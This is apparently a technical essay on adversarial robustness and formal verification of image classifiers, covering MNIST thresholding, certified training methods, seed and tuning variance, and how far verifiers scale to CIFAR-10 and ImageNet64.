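Most MNIST pixels are almost black or white. As Schott and colleagues point out, a classifier can therefore remove many small changes by setting every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. A pixel keeps its thresholded value throughout the ball if its original value is more than ε away from 0.5. At ε = 0.3, this holds for every pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8, so only the greyer pixels along the edges of strokes can flip. If a 7 had no such pixels, every image in the ball would be the same after thresholding, and running the network once would prove the label for all of them. With 30 such pixels, there are 2³⁰ possible thresholded images, or about a billion.

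Photographs lack this protection. Suppose one photograph shows a cat, another shows a lorry, and every pixel in both lies between 0.2 and 0.8. With ε = 0.3, the balls around both photographs contain the uniformly grey image with every pixel at 0.5. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it cannot be robust on both photographs. On MNIST, ε must reach 0.5 before every ball contains this grey image. Work on CIFAR-10 mostly uses ε = 2/255 or 8/255 (about 0.008 or 0.031).

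Schott and colleagues measured how much thresholding helps. They attacked several MNIST classifiers in many ways and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. One classifier was their own design, ABS, which has a separate generative model for each digit and picks the digit whose model makes the image most likely. The table gives the share of images that each classifier still labelled correctly:

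| Classifier | Unaltered | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | Any 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Convolutional network with thresholding | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Mądry's network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS with thresholding | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Thresholding accounts for most of the robustness of two of these classifiers at ε = 0.3, but it does not improve L2 robustness. Schott and colleagues say that Mądry's network performs "not much better" than thresholding. The median distance to the nearest adversarial image they found was indeed 0.34 for both, but accuracy under attack at ε = 0.3 differs by 24 points. The ranking also depends on ε. Mądry's network, which was optimised for 0.3, is more robust than ABS with thresholding at that value, but would be clearly less robust at 0.35.

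All these shares are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. They also don't carry over to photographs. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, ABS labelled only 54% of images correctly before any attack.

Schott and colleagues concluded in 2018 that MNIST was far from solved. Newer networks have proofs at ε = 0.3 for about 94% of test digits, more than the 88% that Mądry's network classified correctly under attack. But these proofs don't answer the objection about other distances. A proof for L-infinity changes up to 0.3 also covers L2 changes up to 0.3, since no pixel can change by more than the L2 distance. However, Schott and colleagues allowed L2 changes of 1.5, and an L-infinity proof at 0.3 doesn't cover turning even one pixel from black to white.

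### Training a network so that proofs succeed

The newer networks come from certified training, which puts a verifier's bounds into the training loss. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes an interval for every unit over the ball around each training image. From these intervals it computes a lower bound on the correct label's margin over each wrong label, then applies the usual classification loss to those bounds instead of the actual margins. The ball starts tiny and gradually grows during training.

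A small example shows why this makes proofs easier. Suppose two hidden units both output the same value z, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6 in the ball, and the margin is 3h₁ − 2h₂. The margin equals z, so it is at least 0.4, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and gives a lower bound of 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. A second network that uses h₁ alone as its margin gives the same answer for every image, and its interval bound is 0.4. The ordinary training loss is the same for both networks. Under IBP, the loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the bound, is 0.69 for the first and 0.51 for the second. IBP training therefore favours networks on which crude bounds are nearly exact. It also favours narrow intervals, which contain zero less often and so leave fewer unstable ReLUs.

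The disadvantage is that IBP also penalises networks that are robust but hard to bound. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained and compared the main methods with the same seven-layer convolutional design. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, IBP reduced ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 67.5%. Newer methods soften the penalty:

- SABR runs PGD first and computes intervals only for a small box around the image that PGD finds.
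- TAPS uses intervals in the early layers and PGD in the rest.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss on PGD's image and the IBP loss.

These softer losses may be lower than the true worst case, so a low training loss proves nothing. A complete verifier has to check each test image afterwards. Mao and colleagues allowed it 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the method with the highest certified accuracy in each setting, which was TAPS on MNIST and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10:

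| Images | ε | Ordinary training: accuracy | Certified training: accuracy | Certified accuracy | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.16% | 98.52% | 98.58% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.56% | 93.95% | 94.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.27% | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

The true share of robust images lies between the values in the last two columns. At 8/255, only 61 of the 10,000 test photographs are undecided, so the network's lack of robustness, rather than a weak verifier, mostly explains the certified accuracy of 35%. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, certified accuracy is almost three times as high, even though each pixel can change by three times as much.

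A network trained on PGD's adversarial images, without any bounds in the loss, withstood attacks on 98.97% of MNIST digits at ε = 0.1, more than any of the certified networks. But the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten digits within the time limit. Ten is a small sample, but it shows that even on MNIST, a network of this size can be too hard to verify if it wasn't trained for verification.

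### Does failure on digits predict failure elsewhere?

The first argument for using MNIST is that verification is fast. Verifying the networks in the table took about 0.6 seconds per digit at ε = 0.1 and about 27 seconds per photograph at ε = 2/255, though on different machines. Researchers can therefore determine whether misclassification is possible for nearly every test digit and find out exactly how much an attack missed.

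Researchers can also compare MNIST results across years. At ε = 0.3, the small real-valued network that Xiao and colleagues trained in 2018 had a certified accuracy of 80.7%. IBP had reached 93.1% by 2021 and 93.8% in Mao and colleagues' comparison. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) raised it to 94.0% with better settings. Part of the early gain comes from larger networks, but accuracy has risen by only 0.9 percentage points since 2021.

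The third argument is that digits make a quick first test, because a defence that fails on MNIST is unlikely to work on harder data. But a defence that passes may still do poorly on harder data. ABS passed, but it classified even unaltered photographs badly. Training on adversarial images also passed, and it helped on photographs, though less than on digits. Mądry and colleagues reported accuracy under attack of over 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 photographs.

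However, the argument concerns failure, and Mao and colleagues' results help test it. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, SABR had a certified accuracy of 93.68%, slightly below the 93.80% of plain IBP. Someone who used that result to choose between them would have dropped SABR, but SABR beat IBP by 63.6% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. TAPS came first on MNIST but fourth of six on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The best weight on the interval loss in MTL-IBP also changed, from 0.5 for MNIST at ε = 0.3 to 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

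So MNIST is a poor guide to which of several working methods is best, but it may still be a good way to rule out defences that don't work at all. Mao and colleagues' comparison can't test the second claim, because all six certified methods did well on digits.

### How much depends on the random seed?

Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, both set by a number called the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seed. They stopped training each one once it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with five minutes per query. To see whether a lucky seed stays lucky, they also compared each network's results on the first 50 images with its results on the other 50:

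| ε | Mean share proved | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |

The accuracies of the ten networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but the high correlations suggest that the networks really differ, since a seed that gave high accuracy on one half of the images also did so on the other. On a second dataset, photographs of Mars that may show frost, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

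These differences between seeds are less extreme if we measure them as distances. The mean share drops by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001 in ε, so two networks' shares can differ by 30 points if one network's proofs reach just 0.001 further. On the usual pixel scale, that is a quarter of a grey level. Le and Cao chose values of ε between those where nearly every proof succeeds and those where nearly every proof fails, which is where seeds matter most. The shares also depend on the time limit, because a timeout counts as a failure.

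Le and Cao's standard deviations come from ten networks with ordinary training, so they don't support the conclusion that the gains of 2 to 10 points claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness are likely unconvincing. Results vary much less with certified training. Over three seeds, Mao and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.21 points on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 0.09 to 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, so a gain of several points is much larger than the variation between seeds. Le and Cao's warning does apply to anyone who trains one ordinary network and reports its proof rate as typical of the design.

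### How much depends on tuning?

Certified training has many settings, and most of them trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos argue that comparing one configuration per method is misleading, because a method can look better just because its configuration strikes a different balance between the two. They instead compare Pareto fronts. A configuration is on the front if no other is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

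For each method and benchmark, they ran an automatic search three times, trying 100 configurations each time and using quick incomplete proofs to guide the search. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the best configurations, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image (300 on MNIST).

Older methods performed better than their reputation suggested. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP, which tightens the final interval bounds with linear ones, reached 60.9% certified and 76.3% ordinary accuracy, up from Mao and colleagues' 57.1% and 67.6%. At 8/255, the highest certified accuracies stayed near 35%, and IBP was among the best methods. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP reached nearly the same results, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos think performance on this benchmark has probably hit a barrier.

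Mao and colleagues trained a five-layer and a seven-layer network with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The verifier found no proof for 771 digits on the first network and 620 on the second. These sets had 526 digits in common, compared with about 48 if the failures were independent. Some digits are therefore hard for both networks, either because they are ambiguous or because interval-based training handles them badly.

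Published figures are probably also too high. Researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test images, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead, test results were worse for every method at ε = 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop.

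### Changes that a pixel-wise ball leaves out

If a white vertical stroke on a black background is two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, shifting it one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. People barely notice the change, but the L-infinity distance is 1 and the L2 distance is 6.3. Proofs for pixel-wise balls of the usual sizes therefore don't show whether a classifier still labels a slightly shifted 7 as a 7. The same goes for small rotations and thicker strokes.

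A verifier can handle some of these changes with a different description of the allowed images. For a shift by a fraction t of a pixel, each new value can be a mixture of the old value and that of the left neighbour:

x′ᵢ = (1 − t)xᵢ + t·xᵢ₋₁, with t between 0 and 1.

This is linear in t, so solvers for ReLU networks can use it directly, and the query has one free input instead of 784. When an image is rotated, each pixel's value changes nonlinearly with the angle. The verifier can split the range of angles into short intervals and bound every pixel on each one, but the bounds allow combinations of pixel values that no single rotation produces.

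Many natural changes in handwriting have no convenient formula. In 2022 Haoze Wu and colleagues proposed learning them from examples with a generative model, and VNN-COMP's dist-shift (distribution shift) benchmark takes this approach. Its network combines a generative model with an MNIST classifier. The generative model takes a digit and a short list of numbers, called a code, and produces a sheared version of the digit, slanted like italic type. The classifier then labels the result. The property file fixes the original digit and lets the code vary within a ball around its average. UNSAT means that the classifier gives the right label for every code in the ball. To find out whether shearing can make the classifier label a 7 as a 3, a user would keep the same inputs and put the winning condition for 3 in the output part of the file.

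Such a proof depends on the quality of the generative model. If the model can't produce some realistic slants, the proof doesn't cover them. If it produces images that no longer look like the original digit, a SAT verdict may be a false alarm. The size of the ball of codes has no direct meaning, unlike a limit in grey levels. Generative models also often contain sigmoid units, which not every verifier supports. According to the 2025 contest report by Kaulen and colleagues, nnenum, which is built for ReLU networks, wasn't entered in this benchmark.

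A ball can also contain images that show a different digit, and a classifier that is robust across the ball labels those images wrongly. With a limit of 12 pixels, for example, someone could add a short bar to the top of a 1 and make it look like a 7. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits so that people read a different digit, while networks with proofs of robustness kept the old label. In a targeted query, the problem appears when the result is SAT. If the solver returns a witness for target 3 that people also read as a 3, the classifier has made no mistake. No solver can detect this, because the constraints don't describe what people see.

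### How far do verifiers get on photographs?

The seven-layer design that Mao and colleagues used has roughly 230,000 ReLUs on a CIFAR-10 photograph, compared with 4,804 in the small MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained networks of this design on three sets of photographs. TinyImageNet has 200 labels and ImageNet64 has 1,000, both with images of 64 by 64 pixels. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image. The table gives averages over six training runs, as shares of all test images:

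| Images | ε | Correct unaltered | Proved robust | Attack succeeded | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 81.59% | 64.43% | 10.97% | 6.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55.18% | 35.05% | 18.78% | 1.35% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 43.86% | 27.61% | 11.56% | 4.69% |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% | 10.27% | 4.23% |

De Palma's method trains a network to imitate the last hidden layer of a teacher, a network of the same design trained on adversarial images, while also minimising a certified loss. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, adding the teacher raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points and ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points. At 8/255, certified accuracy hardly changed. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this larger ε, because networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change do better.

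The verifier could prove almost nothing about the teachers. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the teacher labelled 73.3% of test images correctly under attack, slightly more than the student's 70.7%. But when De Palma ran the verifier on both networks for the first 500 test images, it proved robustness for 64.4% of them on the student and 1.2% on the teacher. At 8/255, it proved none on the teacher. So verifiers can handle networks of this size, but mostly when training has made the bounds tight. Otherwise too many ReLUs stay unstable, and the number of cases grows too large to check in any realistic time. Extra time helps little even on networks trained for proofs. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the Pareto fronts stayed the same.

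Contest entrants also try to verify larger networks. In 2025, they entered at least four of the seven tools in a benchmark built on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. But as with digit classifiers, the number of weights is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify.

For a photograph in the "proved robust" column, the exact answer to every targeted question is that no allowed change produces the target label. For the other photographs, the chosen label still needs its own query. A successful attack yields an image with just one of ImageNet64's 999 wrong labels. Querying each label separately, at 600 seconds per query, could take almost a week for a single photograph. Verifiers can reduce the work by sharing bounds between labels, but neither Mao and colleagues nor De Palma reports how many of these targeted queries a verifier could settle.
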